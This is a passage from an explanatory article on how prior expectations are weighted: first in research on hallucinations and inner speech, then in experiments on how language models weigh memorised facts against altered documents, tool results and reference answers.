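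An older theory applies this to inner speech. When people act, the brain sends a copy of the motor command to its sensory areas, which use it to predict and dampen the resulting sensation. This is why people can't tickle themselves. If the prediction fails when someone silently talks to themselves, the words may seem to come from someone else. The voice would then be a real signal in the brain that the prediction should have dampened.

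*Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) reviews the evidence. In a study of 41 people with schizophrenia or mood disorders, those who heard voices or felt that others controlled them showed no dampening of touches they had made themselves. In another, 19 people with schizophrenia underestimated the force of their own presses less than healthy people did. People with hallucinations and delusions also more often mistook recordings of their own voice for someone else's. The evidence for speech is less consistent, as some studies have linked more severe hallucinations to poorer prediction of one's own speech, but others have not.

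### Different weights for different expectations

Both accounts could be right if the brain gives different weights to different expectations. Leptourgos and Corlett propose that it runs two models side by side. One predicts the results of a person's own actions and cancels them, while the other compares possible causes of what the person hears, including other people. If the cancelling fails, the brain may compensate by relying more on its expectations about causes. Weak predictions of one's own speech would then lead to a strong expectation of another speaker. Researchers gave a small demonstration that this is possible by introducing false prediction errors into a robot's neural network, which then developed excessively strong priors.

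A second proposal is more specific about how the weight varies by level of processing. In psychosis, expectations about simple features such as motion might be weighted too lightly, and those about words and meanings too heavily. The 2017 experiment is hard to reconcile with this proposal, because few sounds are simpler than a single tone. One could reply that the expectation belonged to a higher level because it came from a learned link with a picture, but that would be choosing the level after seeing the result.

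In *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested simple and complex judgements separately in healthy people. In the first experiment, they asked 92 people whether distorted sounds contained a word. Half the sounds were distorted words, and the other half had their high and low frequencies swapped as well, which made them unintelligible. The half of the participants who reported more unusual perceptions in daily life were worse at telling the two apart. On the clearest sounds they scored 1.57 on a standard measure of sensitivity, compared with 1.88 for the others, and only they leaned towards saying there was a word.

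Participants in the second experiment (98 in the analysis) reported which word they heard as a distorted recording became clearer. Beforehand, they either typed their own guess or saw a word on the screen. In half the trials of each kind, the recording did not match the typed or displayed word. When the recording was meant to match a guess, the software synthesised the word the participant had typed and played it.

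People more prone to hallucinations held on longer to their own wrong guesses, but wrong words on the screen did not affect them significantly more than they affected other people. When the word on the screen was correct, they did worse than other people. The effects were small. On a scale from −1 (the report matches the guess) to 1 (it matches the recording), people one standard deviation more prone to hallucinations gave reports about 0.04 closer to their own wrong guess. Some people may also simply prefer to type the same answer again. Still, a single weight for all expectations does not fit this pattern, because people more prone to hallucinations relied more on their own guesses and less on correct words on the screen.

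### Why the same "yes" can have several causes

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such tasks, describes a listener's answers with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well the listener tells tone from noise. The criterion measures how much evidence the listener needs before saying "yes". If z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, then

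sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

criterion = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A hit is a "yes" when a tone was played, and a false alarm is a "yes" when no tone was played. Someone who detects 75 per cent of the tones and reports one on 10 per cent of trials without a tone has a sensitivity of 1.96 and a criterion of 0.30. If the false alarms rise to 30 per cent and the hits stay the same, the sensitivity drops to 1.20 and the criterion to −0.08. Powers and colleagues found this combination of low sensitivity and readiness to say "yes" in their voice-hearers.

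The criterion does not reveal why someone is ready to say "yes". Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, describe a decision that depends on what the listener expects, what the listener hears and how rewarding a "yes" would be. In terms of odds, the listener says "yes" when

expectation odds × evidence odds × reward odds ≥ 1

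Suppose the sound favours silence by 3 to 1. A listener who expects a tone at odds of 4 to 1 will answer "yes" and put the probability of a tone at 57 per cent. A listener with no expectation either way will put it at only 25 per cent, but will also answer "yes" if the rewards favour that answer by 4 to 1.

The following table shows how three different causes can each supply the 4 to 1, and how to tell them apart.

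| Cause | Where the 4 to 1 comes from | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias towards "yes" | A "yes" is more rewarding, though the listener expects tones and silence equally | Change the rewards, or ask which of two sounds contained the tone |
| Slow learning | Tones used to be four times as common as silence, and the expectation has not caught up | Change how often tones occur and follow the answers from block to block |
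| Heavy prior weight | The listener correctly expects odds of 2 to 1, but w = 2 squares them | Make tones rare: odds of 1 to 2 become 1 to 4, and the listener says "yes" too seldom |

Making tones rare is especially informative because a listener biased towards "yes" would still say it too often. Confidence ratings also help if participants rate how sure they are that they heard a tone. If they rate only how sure they are of their answer, the reward may affect those ratings too.

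Martin and colleagues' experiment shows that people can differ in how they learn a prior without differing in how much weight they give it. They paired the tones with pictures of spiders for 218 people and with flowers for the other 229. Among those who saw spiders, people with a stronger fear of them reported more tones that were not played in the early and middle blocks, when tones were still common, and fewer later, when tones had become rare. Their criterion shifted without a change in sensitivity. In the fitted model, this pattern came from faster changes in expectation, with no difference in ν.

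Buck and colleagues simulated listeners with different faults to see which would show two well-established features of people prone to hallucinations: a readiness to report a signal and high confidence in false alarms. They represented a strong prior as slow learning, reasoning that someone with a strong prior changes it little in response to new evidence. Slow learning alone produced neither feature, and noisy hearing produced only the high confidence. Slow learning produced both features if the listener also began with too high an expectation of a signal. Learning faster from signals than from their absence also produced both.

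Slow learning alone fails to explain false alarms in many such tasks because a signal occurs on half the trials, and a listener who starts with even odds and hardly learns still has the right expectation at the end. A heavy prior weight would not help either, since it leaves even odds unchanged. To explain false alarms in such a task, the strong-prior account must also assume that the person started with a wrong expectation. The simulations do not refute the 2017 result, because in that study the early trials taught people to expect a tone and ν measured something other than the speed of learning.

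Buck and colleagues also found that they could not reliably use a standard task to identify the faults they had built into their simulated listeners. They propose varying two things independently from block to block: how often a signal occurs, and how often a "yes" earns an extra reward. In their simulations, this made the faults easier to identify. Listeners who began with too high an expectation and listeners who learned faster from signals also differed in how their confidence changed during a block.

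## Altered documents against a model's memory

An experimenter can create a conflict between a language model's parametric knowledge and its context by changing one fact in a document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, a passage reports that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War, and it still answered "Germany".

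### The swapped-fact method

Longpre and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage. A program then replaced the answer throughout the passage, usually with another of the same kind, such as one person's name with another's, and the model answered again. The researchers summarised the results with a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + swapped answers)

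The researchers mainly tested T5, which they trained further on questions paired with passages. The version trained on Google searches kept the original answer in up to 20 per cent of cases, and the version trained on news stories in up to 75 per cent. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent in a model with 60 million weights to at least 50 per cent in one with 11 billion. The model often gave neither the original answer nor the substituted one. When the researchers changed the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" from "The Crazy Chicken" to "Chile", it answered "the oiled bird".

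Part of this reliance on memory came from training. Models trained with poorly chosen passages, many of which did not contain the answer, ignored altered passages more often than models trained with good ones. Giving the passages little weight was reasonable in training, and the models continued to do so in the test.

### Coherent passages

A passage whose answer has been swapped often still contains evidence for the original answer. If someone changes "Washington D.C." to "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States, the same sentence may still mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, avoided this by having ChatGPT write whole passages that contradicted a model's own answer. One described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France, and mentioned a royal palace and the government's website.

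When every passage supported the other answer, ChatGPT kept its own in only 3.7 per cent of the cases where it chose one of the two, and GPT-4 in 8.9 per cent. With swapped passages, both had mostly kept their own answers. Switching was not always a mistake, since ChatGPT's own answers to these questions were wrong about as often as they were right before the researchers filtered them. But if ChatGPT can write a coherent passage for any answer, coherence is poor evidence that the answer is true.

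Xie and colleagues also gave the models one passage supporting each answer. GPT-4 then chose its own answer in 65.4 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 43.0 per cent. The researchers call this preference confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that one already agrees with. But under Bayes' rule, two equally convincing passages cancel out and leave the prior odds unchanged. An ideal reasoner would then choose its own answer every time, so these models may have favoured their own answers too little.

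The effect of order is harder to justify, because multiplying two likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order. PaLM 2, a Google model, chose its own answer in 38.6 per cent of cases when the passage supporting that answer came first, and in 72.2 per cent when the passage came second.

### ClashEval

Longpre and colleagues counted "Germany" as a mistake because they wanted the model to follow the passage, but it is the right answer for someone who wants to know whom the United States fought. If a test contained only false documents and rewarded models for rejecting them, a model could pass by ignoring every document.

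In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore used both true and false documents. They had GPT-4o write questions from web pages on drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, and tested six leading models of the time on 1,294 of these questions. They altered the answers in the documents by set amounts, multiplying most numbers by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names and places to three degrees, so "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

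Wu and colleagues defined two kinds of error, using the answer that a model gave without any document as its prior:

prior bias = P(final answer wrong, given that the document is right and the prior answer is wrong)

context bias = P(final answer wrong, given that the document is wrong and the prior answer is right)

The table shows how often each model followed the document or kept its own answer. In the remaining cases it gave some other answer.

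| Model | Only own answer right: followed document | Only own answer right: kept own | Only document right: followed document | Only document right: kept own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
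| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

All six models changed a correct answer far more often than they kept a wrong one. Wu and colleagues also list a context bias of 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 15.7 per cent for Claude Opus, but these figures are half the rates in the table, so they are not comparable with them.

The models followed altered documents less often when the altered value was less plausible. They also followed them less often when they were more confident, as measured by the average probability they gave to the tokens of their own answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the rate of following documents fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of both effects, because a confident answer has higher prior odds and an absurd value has a low prior probability. But moving from 50 to 90 per cent confidence multiplies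 the prior odds by nine, and it lowered the rate by at most 18 points. So small a drop would fit Bayes' rule only if the documents were very strong evidence.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams. The unaltered document gave 30. GPT-4o kept its answer when the document was altered to give 3, 12 or 300 milligrams, but adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45. The true document therefore corrected a mistake, while the version that gave 45 produced a more dangerous one. Distance from the model's own answer doesn't explain this, because 12 is closer to 20 than 45 is. GPT-4o may have learned of patients who take more than 12 milligrams a day, which would rule out 12 as a maximum but not 45.

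Some of the reference answers are doubtful. One of the paper's examples gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of over 700 kilometres an hour.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple remedy. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for models usually being more confident when they have one, and used the answer with the higher adjusted confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent, but the model also kept about four times as many of its own wrong answers.

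### Newer models and the wording of the question

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the simplest version, a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, came before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question, and the next message introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees." In a third version, with 100 questions, the model was told to answer from its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

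| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Instructions to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

A bare false sentence, without the supporting detail in Xie and colleagues' passages, was enough to mislead the models here. Once the models had given their own answer, they were more likely to keep it if the subject was familiar. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 94.6 per cent of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, and on 71.0 per cent of questions about those with the most.

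Stating an answer provides no new evidence about who directed a film, so it would not make an ideal reasoner more attached to that answer. But the message also showed that sources disagreed, which could be a reason for caution. The models initially answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of these conflicts were between two wrong answers.

When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time. This is not a mistake, because the question is then about what the document contains rather than who directed the film.

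In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights. Their basic prompt was a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as in 2021, but model families differed widely. Several of the smaller models could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement, so their acceptance of a false author does not show how they weigh their knowledge against the prompt.

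Irrelevant changes to the prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers put about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers in which Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital rose from 29 to 93 per cent. In other model families, the same text sometimes lowered this share, by up to 39 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 points. A single prior weight can't describe a model whose answers depend this much on wording.

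### Graders that override the reference answer

Developers often use a language model to grade another model's answers against a reference answer. What the grader learned in training about the correct answer should get zero weight in this task, because the grader only has to check whether an answer matches the reference.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders on four sets of questions. The researchers replaced each reference with a false one, then asked the grader to judge one answer that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. When they picked the false references at random, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent.

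A grader that relied entirely on memory would score near zero, because it would reject the answer that matched the false reference and accept the other. One that rejected both answers would score 50 per cent. Across the graders, scores fell most on answers that matched the false reference, so GPT-4o probably often rejected both, as though an answer had to agree with the reference and with its memory.

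The graders could do the task when there was no conflict. A grader's accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was a false answer the grader itself had given. Graders departed from the reference more often on stable facts than on fast-changing ones. Augenstein described the opposite pattern in question answering, where passages shifted models' answers more on facts that never change, so the effect of stability seems to depend on the task.

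Asking a model to reason step by step did not always help. On science questions, it increased GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random references, but reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Training a model to reason may work better. With random references, Qwen-3-30B's accuracy on these questions fell by 49.3 points, compared with 13.8 for the version trained to reason.

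### Memory heads and context heads

Each attention layer in a language model contains several heads, which work in parallel and can draw on different earlier positions in the text. The model's score for each possible next token is roughly the sum of contributions from its parts, so a researcher can calculate how much each head adds to the scores for "Warsaw" and "London".

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, examined the 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b. Some heads, which they called memory heads, consistently favoured the memorised capital, while others, which they called in-context heads, favoured the false one in the context. When they multiplied the output of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its effect, the model gave the false capital 88 per cent of the time and the memorised one 4 per cent. Increasing the share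 of memorised answers was harder, and the method did not work reliably on other kinds of question.

An attention head's effect can also depend on the document. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Switching off one head raised the probability of the document's answer by 13 percentage points when the conflict was a single swapped sentence, but lowered it by 17 points when the conflict was a coherent passage. Two of the four most influential heads had effects that reversed in this way.

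This happens because a head works on the output of earlier layers. A coherent passage changes that output, so the head contributes something different even though its weights are fixed. For the same reason, the effects of changing several heads do not simply add up. With coherent passages, switching off the most effective head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 3 to 12 per cent. Switching off the top three raised it to 24 per cent, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14 per cent. Li and colleagues worked around this by running the model twice. They recorded the outputs of a few dependable heads in the first run and added scaled copies of those outputs in the second.

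*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports that when a question names its subject in text, early attention to the document suppresses the later layers that would otherwise add stored facts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) identifies attention heads that shift some attention to irrelevant text and then contribute less to the correct answer.

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) looked for the part of the network's activity that tracks how authoritative a claim sounds. They stated some false claims confidently, such as "The grass is definitely purple", and presented others as unverified rumours. Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident claims 90 per cent of the time and the rumours 14 per cent. A careful reader would also give a rumour less weight.

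The researchers averaged the network's internal activity for each kind of wording and took the difference to get a direction in that activity. They then swapped the values along this direction between matching prompts. This narrowed the gap between confident claims and rumours by 68 per cent in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo. If these values alone controlled the choice, the swap would have reversed the gap. The direction is also not a general control for how much a model relies on its context. A direction learned from questions about colours narrowed the gap on questions about materials by only 9 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a direction learned from materials.

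In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found an exponent inside the network that is closer to a prior weight. It falls as the context becomes more informative, but it applies to how common each token is, not to what the model knows about the world.

### How often should a model follow a document?

The right answer depends on how often documents are wrong, and ClashEval deliberately contains far more errors than ordinary documents do. Its figures allow a rough calculation for GPT-4o, which answered 46.7 per cent of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1 per cent with a correct one. With an altered document, it could be right only by keeping a correct answer of its own, which it did 32.7 per cent of the time. That gives 0.467 × 0.327, or 15.3 per cent. If a fraction e of documents is wrong, GPT-4o's overall accuracy is

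0.941 × (1 − e) + 0.153 × e

This stays above 46.7 per cent until e reaches about 0.6, so GPT-4o would do better with documents than without them as long as fewer than about three in five were wrong. If only one in a hundred were wrong, GPT-4o and Claude Opus would score almost the same, 93.3 and 93.2 per cent, although GPT-4o gave up correct answers about twice as often in the test. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is wrong for questions about drug doses. It also assumes that errors occur at random, but someone planting false documents would choose where to put them.

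An experimenter can't tell from how often a model follows documents whether it has a weak prior or gives a strong one too little weight. To measure the weight, the experimenter has to know how reliable the document is and how strong the model's prior was before it read the document.

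## A wrong calculator and a record of coin tosses: measuring the weight

Suppose a language model has to answer 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, without writing out any working, and the user mentions that a calculator showed 137. How far this report should move the model depends on how strongly it favoured 127 beforehand and how often such reports are wrong. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the odds a model gave each answer before they showed it any report. This let them estimate the prior weight, which ClashEval did not attempt.

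### The evidence-integration law

An ideal reasoner would start with the calculator. Suppose it is right two times in three, and one in ten of its mistakes on this sum is 137. If the true answer is 137, the probability of seeing 137 is 2/3. If the true answer is 127, it is 1/3 × 1/10, or 1/30. The likelihood ratio in favour of 137 is therefore 2/3 divided by 1/30, which is 20. In general, for a source with reliability r that produces this particular error in a fraction d of its mistakes,

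likelihood ratio = r / ((1 − r) × d)

The model's own opinion of 137 does not appear in this formula, because the prior odds already contain it.

Real models may count their prior for more or less than they should, so Kawada and Kellis let the exponent vary. After a report of some value, the probability of each possible answer y is proportional to

(prior probability of y)ʷ × F(y)

where F is an evidence factor that differs from 1 only for the reported value. Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another gives the odds form:

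final odds = (prior odds)ʷ × evidence factor

The same rule described the driver on the mountain road. For an ideal Bayesian, w is 1 and the evidence factor is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model's prior odds are 100 to 1 for 127 over 137, and the calculator's report gives 137 an evidence factor of 20. At a prior weight of 1, 127 stays ahead by 100/20, or 5 to 1. At a prior weight of 0.4, the prior odds shrink to 100^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, and 137 moves ahead by 20/6.3, or about 3 to 1. The lower weight switches the model from the right answer to the wrong one, although the calculator's report was too weak to justify the change.

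### Weights in nine models

Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

log final odds = w × log prior odds + log evidence factor

Kawada and Kellis needed several points for each sum to find the slope, so they used wrong values at set distances from the truth, such as 128, 137, 138, 156 and 157 for the sum above. They first recorded the probability the model gave each value with no report in the prompt. Then they showed the model one of the values and recorded its odds relative to the correct answer. The slope across the values is the prior weight.

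The weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine open models, so all nine discounted their priors. The points lay close to a straight line, as the law requires. The weight was lower when the value came from a tool the model had called than when a user mentioned it.

| Model | Prior weight, value from user | Prior weight, value from tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
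| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

For Gemma-4-E4B, the weight was 0.00, so its own preferences between the candidates had no effect once a tool result supported one of them. Tool results also had a larger evidence factor, which further increased their influence. The tool's name had little effect, but the user's wording had a large one. All nine models accepted a wrong value more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points, even though no calculator was involved in either case.

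A weight below 1 may be justified if the source tends to make the same errors as the model. A wrong value to which the model assigns a high probability would then also be one that the source often reports by mistake. Such a report is weaker evidence, so even an ideal reasoner would show a slope below 1. This explanation fits human users, who make slips in mental arithmetic, better than it fits calculators. But the measured weights were closer to 1 for users, so it cannot explain the difference between the two columns.

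A better defence of the low weight is that the models are overconfident. The study used sums that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong when it answered without working. On 77 to 96 per cent of the sums that qualified for one part of the study, the model gave its most common wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, by median margins that ranged from about 18 to 1 in one model to nearly 15,000 to 1 in another. If a model gives odds of 100 to 1 but is right only about six times for every time it is wrong, a prior weight of 0.4 would correct the error by reducing those odds to about 6 to 1. But Gemma-4-E4B had the same prior whether the value came from a user or a tool, so overconfidence cannot explain why its weight was 0.60 in one case and 0.00 in the other.

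### Tools that repeat a model's own errors

Two calculators that are wrong equally often can mislead a model to very different degrees, depending on which wrong values they report. Kawada and Kellis collected 48 unaided answers to each sum and picked out the model's most common wrong answer. They compared it with wrong values that were about as far from the truth but had never come up in those answers. Gemma-4-31B accepted reports of its own most common wrong answer 65 per cent of the time and reports of the other values 6 per cent of the time. For the two Llama models with 70 billion weights, the rates were 99 per cent and 63 to 66 per cent.

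The law explains the difference. With a prior weight of 0.4 and an evidence factor of 20, a wrong value that starts 100 to 1 behind the truth ends up about 3 to 1 ahead, while one that starts 10,000 to 1 behind is still 2 to 1 behind. An ideal reasoner would also find the first value more believable than the second, so favouring plausible errors is not a fault in itself. In practice, the typical error was usually ahead of the truth before any report, and the report only confirmed it.

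Developers who test a model with random wrong results will therefore underestimate the harm a faulty tool can do. The worst case is a tool that fails in the same way as the model. A second language model from the same family, used as an assistant or a checker, may well fail this way.

The harm also depends on how well the model would do alone. If G is its accuracy without the tool, and A and B are its accuracies when the tool is right and wrong, then consulting the tool pays off if the tool's reliability exceeds

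(G − B) / (A − B)

On sums that one model solved 76 per cent of the time, a calculator value that was off by one cut its accuracy to 22 per cent. If a correct value raised the model's accuracy to 99 per cent, the calculator would have to be right at least 70 per cent of the time to be worth consulting. On sums that a model almost never solved, a value that was off by one raised accuracy from 0.4 to 16 per cent, so even a calculator that was always off by one would have helped.

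It could help because a report of 128 also raised the probability of nearby values, including 127. Strictly, this breaks the law, which applies the evidence factor only to the reported value. But the reported value gained far more than any other single value, so the law is still a fair approximation for whether a model adopts what it is shown.

### Checking an answer and using the check

A model can check the last digit of a calculator's answer without working out the whole sum. For 4 × 28 + 15, 4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 = 7, so the answer must end in 7. This rules out 138 but not 137. Llama-3.1-8B accepted values that were 10 too high 63 per cent of the time and values that were 11 too high 36 per cent of the time, as though it had made this check. But values with the right last digit also had higher prior probabilities. When Kawada and Kellis compared values with equal priors, the difference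 disappeared in Llama-3.1-8B, though both Gemma models still favoured values with the right last digit.

Logic puzzles gave a clearer test, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution must satisfy all of them. You can see just by reading this condition that it fails if A is false, B is true and C is false. Finding values for many letters that satisfy dozens of conditions at once can take a long search.

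The researchers gave twelve models faulty solutions to puzzles in two tasks. In the first, they asked whether a solution was valid and let the model write out its working. Eleven models rejected at least 90 per cent of the faulty solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73 per cent. In the second, the model had to solve the puzzle itself, and a user or tool offered it the same faulty solution. The models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the solutions they had rejected in the first task. Qwen3-32B adopted all of the faulty solutions, even though it had rejected them all when asked to check them.

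A model that copied a faulty solution may not have known it was wrong. When solving the puzzle, it had to reply with the solution and nothing else, so it could not write out the check that had worked so well in the other task. When the researchers also forbade written working in the checking task, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at telling valid solutions from faulty ones. The instructions also did not let a model say that it had no solution, and some models could hardly ever find one. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6 per cent of the puzzles on its own, so copying a faulty solution would have made little difference to its accuracy.

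Still, models that are allowed to work through a question don't always do so. On questions about physics and molecular biology, the researchers allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working before the answer. Ten of the twelve models typically used 33 or fewer, and most of the models didn't make the check that could have protected them from the wrong answer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, and it adopted the wrong answer less often the more it wrote. It did so 93 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once, 45 per cent in the third of its replies with the least working, and 21 per cent in the third with the most.

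### Interventions inside the network

Kawada and Kellis also traced how a reported number influences the answer, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. They used the model's internal activity to estimate which answer was leading. Before they showed any value, the model's typical error led on 48 per cent of the sums and the correct answer on 13 per cent. When they showed the typical error, it led on 98 per cent. The report mainly strengthened the model's leaning towards the error and hardly weakened its leaning towards the correct answer.

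Llama adopted the number 86 per cent of the time when the prompt made it look like an answer, but only 33 per cent of the time when the prompt attributed it to an unrelated problem.

To find where in the model the number affects the final odds, the researchers ran the model with one value in the prompt, then replaced part of its activity with activity from a run with a different value. Replacing the activity at the number's position had the most effect in the early layers, but in the later layers it had less effect than replacing the activity at the position where the answer begins. The two effects were equal about 79 per cent of the way through Llama's layers and 81 per cent of the way through Qwen3-8B's.

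In another experiment they stopped later positions in the text from attending to the reported number in layers 20 to 28 of Llama's 32. The probability of the typical error fell almost to its level without a report, while blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question had almost no effect. The model's original preferences were therefore still present and could return once the number's influence was removed. In seven models, blocking attention at a similar depth removed 39 to 71 per cent of the report's effect.

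The researchers then looked for the last-digit check in the network activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, they found a direction that separated values with the right last digit from values with the wrong one, slightly better in Llama. But pushing the activity along this direction changed only Gemma's answers. Its acceptance of the reported values rose from 37 to 53 per cent over the range of pushes. Llama's activity contained the information that a value failed the check, but its answers didn't depend on it.

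A model's statements about a reported value may not reveal what determined its answer either. Llama adopted the reported value on 28 of 60 sums. The researchers reduced this to zero by swapping in activity from runs in which it had not adopted the value. When asked before answering, Llama called the value correct on 58 sums, with or without the swap. The verdicts it gave after answering changed with the answer. It then called the value correct on 29 sums without the swap and on none with it.

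### When a tool result should revise a strong belief

Arithmetic without working is an artificial task, and in ordinary use models reason at length and call tools themselves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions with and without access to Python and Wikipedia. They described a revised belief as a compromise:

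log final odds = (1 − λ) × log prior odds + λ × log tool odds

All the odds here are for the correct answer. The tool odds are those the tool's material supports, and λ, from 0 to 1, is the authority the model gives the tool. If a model starts at 99 to 1 and the tool's material supports only 9 to 1, an even compromise lowers the model's odds to the square root of 99 × 9, about 30 to 1, so it becomes less sure of a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues proved that the best λ is zero when the prior log odds are at least as high as the tool's average log odds. When the prior log odds are lower, giving the tool some authority helps.

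This threshold suits a choice between two rival judgements of the same question. It is too strict for independent evidence, which Bayes' rule multiplies instead of averaging. If the odds for the correct answer are 99:1 and a second witness supports it by 9:1, the odds should rise to 891:1, even though the second witness is less certain. The threshold also requires knowing which answer is correct, so a model could not apply it directly.

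The results roughly matched the prediction. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, a tool turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 15.2 per cent of the cases where the prior was stronger than the estimated support from the tool, and in 0.5 per cent of the others. Some of this gap is inevitable, because only an answer that starts out correct can be turned into a wrong one. To see how much, the researchers randomly reassigned the changes in log odds among questions from the same source and of similar difficulty. This still produced drops from above to below 50 per cent in 10.2 per cent of the strong-prior cases, against 15.3 per cent in the real data. About two thirds of the apparent effect could therefore arise without any special tendency to defer to tools when the prior is strong.

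Using a tool sometimes did harm even when the tool's output was correct. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. Without a tool, the model gave a probability of 0.99 to the correct option, which listed both 98,770 and the equivalent expression for choosing 3 things from 85. Python calculated both expressions as 98,770. The model then switched to an option that listed only the number, again with a probability of 0.99. It had misread evidence that supported its original answer, so no change to the prior weight would have fixed the mistake.

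Zhao and colleagues tested how much the presentation of evidence matters by taking misleading clues from cases like these and giving each clue to three models in different ways. On average, the clue overturned a confident correct answer 50 per cent of the time when it was presented as a tool result, 69 per cent when it appeared in a prompt that asked the model to reflect on its answer, and 19 per cent when it was presented as a tool result with a warning to limit its authority.

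They also proposed a rule that needs no answer key. The model answers once with tools and once without, and if the answers differ, the rule selects the one to which the model assigns more certainty. On such disagreements, the rule beat an existing confidence-based method by 10 to 13 percentage points, but it selected the right answer in only 34 to 39 per cent of them, partly because both answers were often wrong.

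### From one report to many

A prior weight other than 1 also makes the order of messages matter. Suppose a model with a prior weight of 0.4 favours 127 by 100 to 1. One message supports 137 with an evidence factor of 20, and another supports 127 just as strongly. For an ideal reasoner, the two messages cancel and the odds stay at 100 to 1. If the message for 137 comes first, the model moves to about 3 to 1 for 137, then discounts that belief when the second message arrives and finishes at about 13 to 1 for 127. In the opposite order, it finishes at about 3 to 1 for 137.

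Kawada and Kellis found that the models gave more weight to later messages, which may help explain why PaLM 2 chose its own answer more often when the passage supporting it came second. However, the models largely ignored an exact repeat of an earlier message, which was right because a repeat adds no evidence.

Every belief a model forms from its context is a prior for whatever comes next. We can measure how much new evidence it takes to overturn such a belief by counting coin tosses.

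### What a belief is worth in observations

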